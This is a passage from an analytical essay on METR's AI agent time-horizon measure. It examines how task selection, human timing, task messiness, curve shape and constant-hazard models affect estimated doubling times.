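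The new doubling time of 131 days is just inside TH1's 95% confidence interval of 129 to 211 days. As METR points out, that interval describes how much the estimate might vary with an entirely new set of tasks, whereas about two thirds of the tasks in TH1.1 came from TH1. A shift this large despite the overlap suggests that a completely new suite could change the doubling time even more.

The two trends since 2019 have almost identical doubling times, 195.8 days and 196.5 days. This is weaker evidence of stability than it appears, because both lines use the same TH1 horizons for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. That may not matter much for GPT-2 and GPT-3. They fail all the HCAST tasks, so their horizons come from SWAA, which still has 66 tasks. But GPT-3.5 passes 95% of SWAA and 1% of HCAST, so its horizon depends heavily on the shortest HCAST tasks. The horizons of the two versions of GPT-4 fell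 by a third and by more than half on the new suite, and GPT-3.5's might have fallen a good deal too.

The recent trend seems to depend more on the task mix than on how human time is measured. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) varied the treatment of human times in several ways and found that each variation changed doubling times by less than 10%.

### A few tasks at the frontier

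TH1 had only 14 tasks between one and four hours long, although the frontier horizon was in that range for most of 2025. Six of the 14 took between two and four hours, and most of those came from cybersecurity contests. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on roughly 60% of attempts at the one-to-two-hour tasks but failed all six longer ones. METR's curve therefore crossed 50% just below one hour. With six longer tasks of another kind, the same model could easily have had a longer horizon.

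The new suite has more long tasks, which made the estimates more precise. The upper end of Opus 4.5's confidence interval was 4.4 times its central estimate on TH1 and 2.3 times on TH1.1. But a handful of tasks can still have a large effect on the estimates for the best models.

In March 2026, Alex Barry recalculated horizons for METR using only private tasks, whose instructions and solutions METR has not published. This excluded 34 of the 228 tasks: one from SWAA, 28 from HCAST, and all five from RE-Bench. Most models' 50% horizons changed by 5 to 10%, some up and some down. Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.

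Almost all of that fall came from RE-Bench. Opus 4.5 already passed every run of one of its five tasks, and these are the other four:

| RE-Bench task | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Turn GPT-2 into a good chatbot | 0% | 100% |
| Build a program around GPT-3.5 to solve coding problems in Rust | 25% | 100% |
| Predict the best model size from small training runs | 25% | 86% |
| Repair a scrambled neural network | 50% | 100% |

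A model may have been trained on the answers to public tasks. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on any of these tasks, and simple checks showed no sign that Opus 4.6 had memorized them. Barry thought the scores were legitimate. RE-Bench tasks involve optimizing something, and Opus 4.6 is especially good at that kind of work.

If so, the 12-hour figure depends partly on how many of the suite's long tasks are optimization problems. On private tasks alone, the doubling time between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 is about 131 days instead of 57, assuming Opus 4.5's horizon is unchanged. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.6, it is about 122 days instead of 97.

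Barry considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty in the horizons, larger than the choice of curve or the noise in human times. METR's confidence intervals include this uncertainty, and often extend from half to double the central estimate. But they are calculated by resampling the kinds of task METR already has, so they don't reflect how other kinds would change the estimate.

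### Horizons in other fields

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (July 2025) examined whether software was unusual. It estimated horizons from nine existing benchmarks, with almost no new runs. Each benchmark had public scores for many leading models and allowed some estimate of how long the tasks take humans.

METR fitted a version of the usual logistic curve that allows for lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions. For some benchmarks, it had scores for individual tasks or for groups of easy, medium and hard tasks, and could estimate each model's horizon and slope together. For others, it had only one overall percentage per model, which can't determine both the horizon and the slope, so it assumed the average slope from its own suite, 0.6 in base-2 logs (0.87 in natural logs), and searched for the horizon that would produce the observed score.

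A wrong slope can badly distort the doubling time. If every question on a benchmark takes a person 30 minutes and scores rise from 50% to 80% over a series of models, METR's assumed slope of 0.6 gives a rise in horizon from 30 to 148 minutes, or 2.3 doublings. If the true slope is twice as steep, the horizon rises only to 67 minutes, or 1.15 doublings, and the true doubling time is twice the estimate. METR saw an error in this direction when it applied the rough method to LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems with a much steeper slope. The rough method did better on METR's own suite, where its horizons were always within a factor of two of the standard ones and usually within 25%.

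METR found large differences between fields in both the length of horizons and their growth:

| Field | Benchmarks | 50% horizon | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions, contest maths, software | GPQA Diamond, MATH, Mock AIME, LiveCodeBench, METR's suite | roughly 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months |
| Visual computer use | OSWorld, WebArena | 40 to 100 times shorter | similar |
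| Driving | Tesla's self-driving software | not comparable | about 20 months |

METR's own suite was in the middle of the first group, with a doubling time of about 4 months for recent models. Horizons for computer use were about two years behind that group's. Horizons in every field grew exponentially or slightly faster.

When a suite mixes fields with different growth rates, its doubling time differs from that of each field. The time horizon for contest maths doubled about every 3 months, or four times a year, and the horizon for driving doubled about 0.6 times a year. If success fell equally steeply with the log of task length in both fields, a suite with equal numbers of both kinds of task at every length would have a horizon that doubled 2.3 times a year, or about every 5 months. METR's suite also mixes fields, namely software engineering, cybersecurity and machine learning. In November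 2025, AISI found a doubling time of 8 months for cybersecurity tasks, twice METR's 4 months, though differences in models and methods could account for some of that gap.

The human times in this study are much rougher than those in METR's suite. Thomas Kwa timed himself on MATH questions. For Mock AIME, which imitates a contest with 15 questions in 180 minutes, he assumed the longest question takes five times as long as the shortest. He then raised the time estimates to allow for people who fail the questions, using success rates from 98% on the first question down to 10% on the last. For OSWorld, METR made this correction by dividing the human time by the success rate. If it did the same here, the correction widened the range of times from 5-fold to about 49-fold, or from 2.3 doublings to 5.6. Without it, the doubling time for contest maths would be about 7 months instead of 3.

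These benchmarks are also not a representative sample of human work. METR noted that people tend to build benchmarks for skills on which they expect progress soon, and that tasks that are easy to run and score are also easy to train models on. The benchmarks cover hardly any of the skills needed for management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States. Visual computer use was the only field with very short horizons, so the study can't show whether fields that lag behind usually catch up.

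### Where human time barely predicts success

METR excluded a benchmark from its main results if more than half of the models had a slope below 0.25 in base-2 logs, or 0.36 in natural logs. At that slope, doubling a task's length multiplies the odds of failure by only 1.28, so the fitted horizon is a poor measure of what the model can do.

Video-MME, a benchmark of questions about videos, failed this test. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly for videos under two minutes and 67.4% for videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending that trend gives a 50% horizon of more than 1,000 minutes, or about 17 hours of video. This does not mean the model could do 17 hours of human work. Even the time a person needs depends only loosely on the length of the video, because they can skip to the relevant part.

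To check whether irrelevant footage was the cause, METR ran GPT-4o-mini on CG-Bench, which marks the segments needed to answer each question. Each doubling of the relevant footage lowered success by less than one percentage point, and the confidence interval included zero. METR suspects that a question about a long video involves about as many steps as one about a short video.

A job's price was also a poor substitute for the time a human needs to do it. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance software jobs, o1 did about as well on expensive jobs as on cheap ones. This surprised METR, because the jobs resemble the tasks in HCAST.

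The relationship between human time and models' success can also weaken as models improve. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, the weaker GPT-4 Turbo did worse on questions that take people longer, while the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did about equally well on all of them. METR left out such models individually. This avoids plotting meaningless horizons, but the doubling times therefore come only from fields and periods in which human time predicts success reasonably well.

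### Messy tasks

Much real work is vague, has no clear test of success, or involves several people at once. Kwa and colleagues tried to measure how far their tasks fall short of this messiness. Two contractors and a researcher rated the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks on 16 yes-or-no features that make real work harder. These include whether the task comes from real life, uses up a limited resource, makes an irreversible mistake likely, or takes place in an environment that changes while the agent works. A task's messiness score is the number of these features it has.

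The average was 3.2 out of 16, and no task scored above 8. Writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

Among tasks of equal length, each extra point of messiness lowered agents' success by about 8 percentage points. Doubling the length of a task lowered average success across models by about 7 points, so one more messy feature lowered success roughly as much as making the task a little over twice as long.

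Kwa and colleagues then split the tasks into a messier and a less messy half. On tasks under an hour, success rose by about 40 percentage points in both halves between January 2023 and May 2025, and they found no sign of a plateau on the messier tasks. If messiness shortens all horizons by the same factor, it doesn't change the doubling time, and this result suggests that any effect on the doubling time is small.

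However, equal gains in percentage points aren't equal gains in horizon. A rise from 5% to 45% multiplies the odds of success by about 16, while a rise from 40% to 80% multiplies them by 6. Long tasks in the suite also tend to be messier, and very few short ones are messy, so the data can't fully separate the effects of length and messiness. The researchers chose features that they expected to be hard for the models of the day, which probably exaggerates the effect of messiness and makes the scores less useful for later models.

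The larger gap is between the messiest tasks in the suite and ordinary work. Naam argues that even within computer science, benchmarks select for cut-and-dried tasks because a machine has to judge success or failure. METR's November 2026 update included some tasks that depend on judgment. In one, according to Newsroom America's summary of an MIT Technology Review report, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the results useful. In another, the models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Those results show that the models are weaker at such work than at coding, but a single round of tests can't show whether they are improving at it more slowly.

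### Could the join between SWAA and HCAST explain the acceleration?

Gregory Lewis has suggested that METR's suite alone could produce the apparent acceleration of 2024. The suite is in effect two benchmarks, with SWAA covering tasks that take seconds and HCAST covering tasks that take minutes or hours. If a given improvement in a model raises its score more on HCAST than on SWAA, then models that improve at a constant rate will show a time horizon that grows slowly across SWAA's range and faster across HCAST's, and the trend will bend upward where the two ranges meet.

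Lewis expects this because an HCAST task resembles a chain of SWAA tasks, all of which must succeed, so a small gain on each step can produce a large gain on the whole. With ten steps, raising the success rate per step from 90% to 95% raises the success rate of the whole chain from 35% to 60%. He also plotted METR's raw scores over time and found that they bend upward at about 25%, roughly the score of a model that has mastered SWAA and can do almost nothing in HCAST.

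The chain argument by itself produces only a small acceleration, at least if all steps are equally difficult and independent. To reach 50% success on a chain, an agent needs these rates on each step:

| Steps in the chain | Success needed per step | Odds per step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1.0 |
| 2 | 70.7% | 2.4 |
| 4 | 84.1% | 5.3 |
| 8 | 91.7% | 11.0 |

The odds must rise 2.4-fold for the first doubling and slightly more than 2-fold for each later one. If the odds on a single step grow at a steady exponential rate, doublings of the horizon speed up by at most 27%, mostly in the first two or three. METR's doubling time since 2024 is less than half its doubling time since 2019. Lewis would need some further difference between SWAA and HCAST to explain a change that large.

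The timing is also wrong. Kwa and colleagues give these average success rates:

| Model | SWAA | HCAST |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 65% | 0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 95% | 1% |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 98% | 23% |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 98% | 30% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | 100% | 58% |

GPT-3.5 could already complete nearly all the SWAA tasks, so if joining SWAA to HCAST caused the bend in the trend, the bend should appear between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, before the spring of 2023. But progress was slow for more than a year after GPT-4. Success on HCAST rose by 7 percentage points in the 14 months from GPT-4 to GPT-4o, then by 28 points in the next nine months. The pace therefore changed within HCAST, after SWAA had stopped distinguishing between models.

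Leaving SWAA out is a more direct test. Before they created SWAA, Kwa and colleagues had calculated a trend from HCAST and RE-Bench alone, using models from 2023 and 2024. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3 added, the doubling time was 172 days, but for models from 2024 alone it was about three months. Growth in horizons therefore appears to speed up in 2024 even without a join in the data. This evidence is weak because only two of the models were from 2023. It does support Lewis on a smaller point, that including SWAA may make long-run growth look slower than growth on HCAST. The trend across both parts of the suite has a doubling time of 207 days, although the difference from 172 days is within the margin of error.

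Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon fell by 25% when METR counted every task under 15 minutes as passed. Lewis thinks the join could explain this too, because failures on SWAA flatten the curve for the whole suite. But horizons changed by less than 10% when METR dropped SWAA completely. The short tasks also include many from HCAST, and failures on those probably account for most of the effect.

A distortion within HCAST is harder to rule out. The nearly flat stretch of Nguyen and Fithian's curve, between 2 and 30 minutes, lies almost entirely in HCAST, so it could account for some of the acceleration even though the join doesn't. But it makes the slow year before the acceleration harder to explain, because GPT-4 was already in the flat stretch in March 2023 and its successors should have moved through it quickly.

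Lewis also raises an objection that would apply even without SWAA. The Epoch Capabilities Index sped up in 2024 too, but this may not be independent confirmation, because many new benchmarks for maths, coding and multi-step reasoning appeared around the time developers began training models to reason at length. If both measures shifted toward the tasks at which the new models are best, both could exaggerate the change. Lewis notes that WeirdML, a single benchmark that did not shift in this way, shows no acceleration. But one benchmark can easily miss a real change, and the shift toward reasoning tasks can't explain why progress on the same HCAST tasks was faster after GPT-4o than before.

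METR could test whether the join between SWAA and HCAST causes the 2024 bend by giving each suite a separate slope and checking whether the bend disappears. New tasks in the gap between the two suites would also help, because GPT-3.5's horizon falls there. If models from 2022 and 2023 progressed steadily through the new tasks and the bend remained, the join could not be its cause.

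## Whether longer tasks are harder for AI agents

METR's success curve slopes downward because agents fail long tasks more often than short ones. But "longer tasks are harder" can mean three different things:

- Every longer task is harder than every shorter one.
- Longer tasks are harder on average.
- Multiplying human time by the same factor always adds the same amount of difficulty.

Some long tasks are easier than some short ones, and METR's method allows for that. An agent has a time horizon if longer tasks are harder on average, because its success rate then falls steadily with task length and crosses 50% at a single length. METR's curve also assumes that each doubling of task length adds the same amount of difficulty. An agent can have a time horizon even if that assumption is false, but then one doubling of the horizon may take far more improvement than another.

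### Shannon and Amundsen

*The “Length” of “Horizons”* (2025), an essay critical of METR's measure, expresses doubt that hours can be a common unit for tasks that are hard in very different ways. Claude Shannon took about five years to discover information theory, and Roald Amundsen took about three to get through the Northwest Passage. The essay asks whether Amundsen's achievement was therefore three fifths as hard. Other tasks differ even in what makes them hard. Shovelling a canal across Mexico takes an enormous amount of physical work, while persuading Vladimir Putin to end the war in Ukraine is hard because of the person involved.

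This is a good objection to ranking any two tasks by length, and to using a single horizon for all human work. It is weaker against a claim about averages within one suite, where METR can check whether agents fail the longer tasks more often. The writer concedes that the measure might track progress in a narrower field, and that a measure can be predictive without reflecting anything fundamental. But software may not be narrow enough, since it ranges from making a webpage to inventing the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

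One reader replied that METR's trend is an empirical regularity, like the scaling laws that relate a language model's prediction error to the scale of its training. Those laws are useful even though nobody can explain from first principles why lower error should go with better performance on so many tasks. This is a fair defence of the trend within the range METR has measured, but it doesn't show that the trend extends to work unlike METR's tasks, which was the writer's main worry.

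Another reader pointed out that difficulty depends on the solver, since a contest problem can be easy for anyone who knows the right trick and very hard for everyone else. The reader suggested rating agents and tasks together, like chess players, and counting each agent failure as a win for the task. A task's difficulty would then be estimated from agents' results instead of from how long the task takes a human. Item-response theory works in much the same way, and it lets researchers test how human time relates to difficulty.

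### Human time and success in METR's suite

On METR's suite, longer tasks are clearly harder for AI agents on average. Kwa and colleagues averaged each task's success rate over all their models and plotted it against the logarithm of the time humans take to do the task. A straight line explained about 83% of the variation. On that line, average success is near 100% for a two-second task, 66% for a one-minute task and 4% for an eight-hour task.

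The correlation is this strong partly because the tasks range from one second to 30 hours, or about 17 doublings. Over a range of four doublings, with the same line and the same scatter around it, human time would explain only about a fifth of the variation, assuming tasks are spread evenly. Human time is therefore much better at predicting the difference in difficulty between tasks that take seconds and tasks that take hours than between 10-minute and 40-minute tasks.

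Jonas Moss estimates that one standard deviation of difficulty is worth a 4.7-fold difference in length. If the deviations follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen task is harder than a randomly chosen task half as long only 62% of the time. The figure rises to 85% for a tenfold difference in length and 98% for a hundredfold difference. These percentages would be higher if, as Alex Barry suspects, Moss's spread includes errors in the task lengths.

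Two tasks that agents found especially hard for their length involve guessing a hidden function when every query about it counts against the agent. Kwa and colleagues observed that agents often can't tell whether their answer is right unless they can check it easily. The lack of an easy check makes a task harder for an agent without necessarily making it much longer for a person.

Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026) estimated task difficulty in *BRIDGE* by fitting an item-response model to agents' results, instead of using average success. The model also estimates how sharply each task separates strong AI models from weak ones. They fitted it to results on METR's original 170 tasks and several other benchmarks, then compared the difficulties of METR's tasks with the human times. A straight line again fitted well, with an R² of 0.81, and each extra unit of difficulty went with 2.26 times as much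 human time.

They then used this line to predict human times on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity contest problems with recorded solving times. The R² fell to 0.45, although 92% of the predictions were within a factor of two of the recorded time. They left out problems that no model solved, because the method can't reliably estimate their difficulty.

Liu and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect a straight line. If agents' ability and the logarithm of their horizon both rise steadily over the years, they must rise in proportion to each other. But METR calculated those horizons with a curve that already assumes equal steps, so using this argument to defend that assumption would be circular. A straight line can also fit 17 doublings well overall even if the relationship bends in the middle.

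### Nguyen and Fithian's curve

The nearly flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes is such a bend. They replaced the straight line between log human time and difficulty with a flexible curve that can only rise. Both of their models have the form

log-odds of success = agent's ability − β × task's difficulty

with the same slope β for every agent. In the simpler model, difficulty depends only on human time:

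difficulty = f(log2 human time)

Here *f* is a spline, a series of cubic curves joined smoothly, and the passes and failures determine its shape. If *f* were a straight line, this would be METR's curve with one slope for all agents.

The other model allows tasks of equal length to differ in difficulty:

difficulty = f(log2 human time) + deviation of the task's family + deviation of the task itself

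The model also gives repeated runs less weight, because an agent's runs on the same task tend to agree. In METR's data, 83% of the sets of runs by one agent on one task are all passes or all failures, compared with about 60% if each run were an independent draw at the success rate the straight-line model predicts. An agent that passes a task once will probably pass it again, so six runs on one task are much less informative than single runs on six tasks.

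Within the flat stretch, tasks of different lengths are about equally hard for AI models. The success rates of six models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, including GPT-4o, support this. The flexible curves follow the observed success rates, while a straight-line model has to keep the same slope through the flat region.

To see what this means for horizons, suppose that difficulty rises a tenth as fast between 2 and 30 minutes as it does elsewhere (the exact fraction is made up). Suppose also that agents improve at a steady rate, and that outside this flat stretch the horizon doubles every 196 days and β is equivalent to a natural-log slope of 0.8.

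| Growth in horizon | Time needed | New agent's success at the old horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 3 to 30 minutes | 65 days | 55% |
| 30 minutes to 5 hours | 651 days | 86% |

Both rows show a tenfold increase, so the two increases cover the same distance on METR's chart. In the first row, the new agent does hardly better than the old one on 3-minute tasks, where the old one succeeded half the time. In the second row, the old agent failed half of the 30-minute tasks, and the new one fails about one in seven.

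### How strong the evidence for the flat stretch is

A more flexible curve always fits the data used to fit it at least as well as a simpler one, so Nguyen and Fithian also tested their models on tasks left out of the fit. They divided the 79 task families into five groups and predicted the results for each group using a model fitted to the other four. They measured the errors in four ways, two of which score the overall predictions and two of which score the horizons near 50% and 80% success. They weighted the tasks in three ways, giving 12 comparisons. Both models had smaller average errors than the straight line in all 12.

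Much of the gain comes from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For the strongest models, the straight line and the two flexible models give nearly the same success curves, so the flat stretch has little effect on current frontier horizons. For most individual models, the gain is too uncertain to distinguish from zero, but pooling all the models gives much stronger evidence for it.

The flat stretch could be a fact about AI agents, but it could also come from METR's tasks or how METR timed them. For example, people often spend much of a 5-to-15-minute task reading the instructions. If that share varies for reasons that don't affect an agent, human time tracks difficulty less closely and the curve gets flatter. A fixed amount of reading time would instead make difficulty seem to rise faster with each doubling, because it would bring the recorded times proportionally closer together. Timing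 new tasks of 2 to 30 minutes without the reading would help settle the question.

### Ability estimates that match METR's horizons

Nguyen and Fithian's model estimates each agent's ability directly, as well as its horizon. They call these ability estimates Rasch abilities, after a standard model in educational testing in which every question has the same slope. A given gain in Rasch ability multiplies an agent's odds of success by the same factor on every task.

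Rescaling the abilities to fit METR's chart gave values almost identical to METR's published horizons, with an R² of 0.996. The paper's own horizons are further from METR's, and for some models in the 2-to-15-minute range they fall outside METR's 95% confidence intervals.

The reason is the conversion to minutes. In a straight-line model with one slope for all agents, the log of an agent's horizon is just its ability in different units. Nguyen and Fithian instead convert ability to a horizon with a bent curve, which greatly changes the horizons of agents in the flat stretch. But an agent's ability is estimated from its results on all the tasks, and the flat stretch covers only a small part of the range, so the flat stretch barely affects that estimate. They point out that the match would not have held if the curve had been further from straight.

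METR's published figures may therefore be better measures of ability than of minutes. They come from the straight-line method, and the rescaled abilities follow them closely, so the faster growth since 2024 should appear in the abilities too. The flat stretch can't explain much of that growth. If the horizons were read off the bent curve, the next few doublings after GPT-4o would have taken very little improvement, because its horizon, about 9 minutes on METR's original suite, is in the flat stretch.

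A doubling on METR's chart then represents roughly the same gain in Rasch ability wherever it occurs, but it may not represent a doubling in the length of tasks that the agent completes half the time. The horizons from the bent curve are better estimates for a trend in minutes, and their doubling time is much less regular.

### Predictiveness and comparability

Nguyen and Fithian propose two tests for any measure that expresses AI ability in an outside unit such as human time.

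They test **predictiveness**, which is whether human time predicts how hard a task is for an AI model. If it doesn't, the horizon can increase a lot while success rates stay almost the same at every task length, as in the first row of the table above. They plot each task's estimated difficulty against its human time, and compare the curve with a reference line at which the trend and the scatter account for equal shares of the variation in difficulty. METR's suite passes overall but does badly on tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes.

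The test of **comparability** is whether multiplying the horizon by a given factor means the same thing everywhere on the scale. To check this, each model's predicted success at seven fixed task lengths, from 15 seconds to 16 hours, is plotted against its release date. When the predictions come from a fitted curve, the lines for 4-minute and 15-minute tasks almost coincide, while the others are well apart. METR's suite therefore fails the test between 4 and 15 minutes. The straight-line model cannot reveal this failure because it assumes equal spacing.

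These tests only matter if the measurement is sound in other ways. Nguyen and Fithian assume that METR's tasks are representative of real ones, that one number for each agent's ability and one for each task's difficulty are enough, and that human time has a consistent meaning and METR measures it well. Each of these assumptions is open to doubt. For example, METR had no usable timed attempts for 29% of the tasks and relied on expert estimates instead. The Shannon–Amundsen objection is also aimed at these assumptions, so passing the two tests wouldn't answer it.

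### Freelance jobs and office work

Outside METR's suite, longer tasks are sometimes hardly harder. The SWE-Lancer benchmark consists of roughly 1,400 freelance jobs from Upwork, with total pay of over $1 million. In OpenAI's results, a job's price didn't correlate with success, even though price should be a decent proxy for the hours a job takes. Thomas Kwa wrote in his note for METR that he still didn't know why.

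A price also reflects the client's budget, how urgent the job is and who bargains better. The weak link could therefore be between price and hours rather than between hours and difficulty. Timing a sample of the jobs would show which link is weak.

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, by researchers at MIT FutureTech, reports a much broader test. They began with the tasks in O*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of what people do in each occupation, and used GPT-4 to select those where a language model might cut the time needed by at least 10%. GPT-5 then turned each task into self-contained examples of about 150 words. Five models from a pool of 41, released between June 2023 and August 2025, answered each example in at most 700 words.

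People with experience in the occupation rated the answers from 1 to 9 and estimated how long the task would take a person. An answer counted as a success if it scored at least 7, meaning a manager would accept it without edits. The July 2026 version of the study has 60,845 ratings of answers to 12,078 examples, which cover 6,648 tasks. Most of the examples would take a person between 1 and 10 hours.

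On average, 60% of answers were good enough, and the success rate depended only slightly on the length of the task. These are the values on the study's fitted curve for all models together:

| Human time | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 69% |
| 1 hour | 63% |
| 10 hours | 57% |
| 100 hours | 50% |

A tenfold increase in human time lowered the log-odds of success by 0.27. Using the same method on METR's data, the researchers found a drop of 1.08, four times as large. The 0.27 drop is equivalent to a slope of about 0.12 when human time is measured in natural logs, which is a third of the minimum slope METR requires to consider a benchmark suitable for estimating horizons.

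Taken literally, the fitted curve gives these models a 50% horizon of about 100 hours and an 80% horizon of less than 3 seconds, and neither number is very useful. In 11 of the 22 job families, the slope couldn't be distinguished from zero. Legal work had the lowest success rate of any family, just under 50%, but the data don't show that longer legal tasks were harder than short ones. If success really doesn't depend on task length, an agent has no horizon for that kind of work, however well or badly it performs.

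### Why the labour-market curve is so flat

The researchers considered several explanations for their flatter curve. Their data contain no tasks of a few seconds, but removing the shortest tasks from METR's data only lowered its slope from 1.08 to 0.99. Errors in the workers' time estimates would flatten the curve, but the median error would have to be 5.5-fold to explain the whole difference, which they consider implausible. Combining many models could also flatten it, but with few exceptions the curves for single models weren't systematically steeper.

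They favour the explanation that the tasks differ. METR's are fairly deterministic software and research work, while theirs cover a wide mix of knowledge and skills and often have no single right answer. The field alone probably isn't the reason, because the slope for computer and mathematical occupations was 0.29, almost the same as for all occupations.

The format seems a better explanation for the flatness. An agent in METR's suite may have to take hundreds of actions and recover from its own mistakes, whereas a model in the labour-market study receives all the information it needs and writes one answer. A week-long job condensed into 150 words, which a model can answer in 700, may have lost much of what made it long. The word limit doesn't seem to have mattered much, since 84% of the answers had fewer than 600 words. Random errors in the ratings could also account for some of the flatness.

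Liu and colleagues similarly found flatter success curves on GDPval, a benchmark of realistic tasks from 44 occupations, and on MLE-bench, which uses machine-learning competitions. But they inferred the human times for those tasks from the models' results, so the flatter curves show that these tasks separate strong models from weak ones less sharply, not that longer tasks of this kind are as easy as shorter ones.

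### A doubling time of 2.7 months

A flat curve of success against task length makes doubling times very short. An agent's horizon doubles when its log-odds of success rise by as much as they would fall if a task were twice as long. On the labour-market tasks, that is 0.08, or about 2 percentage points when the success rate is near 60%. With the slope from METR's data, it would be about 8 points.

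The study accordingly found that frontier models' horizons doubled every 2.7 months between the spring of 2024 and the late summer of 2025. Their failure rate in that period fell at a pace that would halve it only every 2.2 to 2.8 years. If the curve had been as steep as METR's, the same yearly gain in log-odds would have produced a doubling time of about 11 months.

The problem is even clearer under stricter quality standards. When the researchers counted only answers better than an average worker's, the doubling time fell to 1.6 months, but the time to halve the failure rate rose to between 3.2 and 4.5 years. An employer who wants fewer bad answers would learn very little from the shorter doubling time.

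Comparing doubling times between fields is therefore risky unless the slopes are similar. A field where horizons double every 2.7 months may be improving more slowly in practice than one where they double every seven months.

### Tasks longer than a day

METR's tasks take up to 30 hours, so they don't show how difficulty changes beyond that. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason the roughly straight relationship must continue, and they draw a hypothetical curve with new flat and steep stretches beyond one day.

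If agents' ability keeps rising at a steady rate, the doubling time at any task length is proportional to how much difficulty rises per doubling of length there. The table shows how long a horizon would take to grow from 24 hours to 167 hours, about a month of work, if the doubling time up to 24 hours is 196 days.

| Extra difficulty per doubling beyond 24 hours | Doubling time | From 24 to 167 hours |
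|---|---|---|
| Half as much as before | 98 days | 9 months |
| As much as before | 196 days | 18 months |
| Twice as much as before | 392 days | 36 months |

Agents improve at the same rate in all three rows. Horizon growth could therefore appear to speed up just because difficulty rises more slowly with length among very long tasks, or appear to slow down because difficulty rises faster there.

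Difficulty might also approach a ceiling. Kwa and colleagues point out that an AI system that can do everything human experts can, at a given success rate, would have an infinite horizon at that rate. If such systems ever exist, horizons must at some point grow faster than exponentially, so their doubling time can't stay constant. For example, if the first doubling takes 196 days and each one after it takes 10% less time than the one before, the horizon becomes infinite after about five and a half years. If each doubling instead takes 10% more time, the tenth takes 462 days.

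Forecasts depend heavily on this choice. Kwa cites a model by the forecasting group AI Futures that has a parameter for how the difficulty of successive doublings changes. Changing that parameter can move the predicted arrival of an automated coder from 2028 to 2050, and Kwa says there is little data for choosing its value.

The shape of the curve will also depend on which long tasks METR adds. Kwa notes that most work that takes people months involves collaboration, which METR's suite leaves out. If METR chose month-long tasks that one person can do from written instructions, difficulty might level off. If it chose tasks involving managers who change their minds and colleagues who need persuading, difficulty might rise steeply, and the same agents would have a longer doubling time.

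## Whether difficulty adds up over the length of a task

Length and mass are on ratio scales because we can combine objects in a way that adds their quantities. Two one-metre planks laid end to end reach two metres, and two one-kilo bags together weigh two kilos. "Twice as long" then means "as long as two of these laid end to end". Temperatures don't add this way, since two buckets of water at 20°C are still at 20°C when poured together.

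Working time adds as length does, since two one-hour jobs take a person two hours. If their difficulty for an AI agent also adds, a two-hour task is twice as hard as a one-hour task in the same sense that one plank is twice as long as another. Passes and fails alone don't determine whether difficulty should be measured by human time, its square or some other power. If difficulty adds, the measure would have to be human time itself, because other powers don't add. With squares, for example, two one-hour tasks would have a total difficulty of 1² + 1² = 2, but one two-hour task would have a difficulty of 2² = 4.

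We first need a measure of difficulty that can add. *When Reasoning Meets Its Laws* (2025) gives the example of two independent questions that a model answers correctly 80% and 70% of the time. It gets both right 0.8 × 0.7 = 56% of the time. Success rates multiply, and logarithms turn multiplication into addition:

−ln 0.8 − ln 0.7 = 0.22 + 0.36 = 0.58 = −ln 0.56

So −ln(success), called "difficulty" below, has the properties a ratio scale needs. It adds, and it is zero for a task that the agent never fails. It adds for two unrelated jobs because the chances of success multiply, but METR doesn't count two unrelated jobs in a row as one longer task. For time horizons, it matters whether difficulty also adds over the first and second hours of a single task.

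### A half-life for AI agents

Toby Ord, who works on AI governance at the University of Oxford, proposed a model in which it does. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), he suggested that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human time, given that it hasn't failed already. Statisticians call the rate of failure at a given point the hazard. With a constant hazard λ,

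success = exp(−λt)

so difficulty is λt. It is zero for a task of zero length, and twice the length means twice the difficulty.

An agent of this kind has a half-life, like a radioactive atom, equal to its 50% horizon. If the horizon is 60 minutes, the agent succeeds on 71% of 30-minute tasks, 50% of one-hour tasks and 25% of two-hour tasks. Doubling the length squares the success rate. Ord used this to explain why an agent that can do one day's work can't necessarily do two. If it has a 50% chance of finishing Monday's work, it has only a 25% chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

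The model also fixes the horizon at every other success rate *p*, as ln *p*/ln 0.5 times the 50% horizon:

| Success rate | Share of the 50% horizon | If the 50% horizon is one hour |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.322 | 19 minutes |
| 90% | 0.152 | 9 minutes |
| 99% | 0.0145 | 52 seconds |
| 99.9% | 0.0014 | 5 seconds |

METR's measured 80% horizons are shorter than the predicted 0.32 of the 50% horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough to 0.32 given the noise. But Kwa and colleagues reported ratios from 0.17 to 0.25 across models, and if the gap were only noise, some models should have been above 0.32. The ratio for Claude Opus 4.5 is 0.09.

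Ord argued for the exponential model because it has one parameter instead of the two in METR's logistic model, and seemed to fit about as well. He judged the fit by eye, drawing exponential curves over METR's charts for six agents. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) reports that, on a collection of mathematical programming problems, the two kinds of curve ranked AI models similarly and gave horizons of the same order of magnitude.

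Ord noticed that people didn't fit the constant-hazard model. The baseliners had a 50% horizon of about an hour and a half, which under the model implies less than 1% success on 12-hour tasks, but their actual success rate was above 20%. He thought people might be better at repairing earlier mistakes, or that the graph might be misleading because it combined people of different ability.

### Hazards that seem to decline

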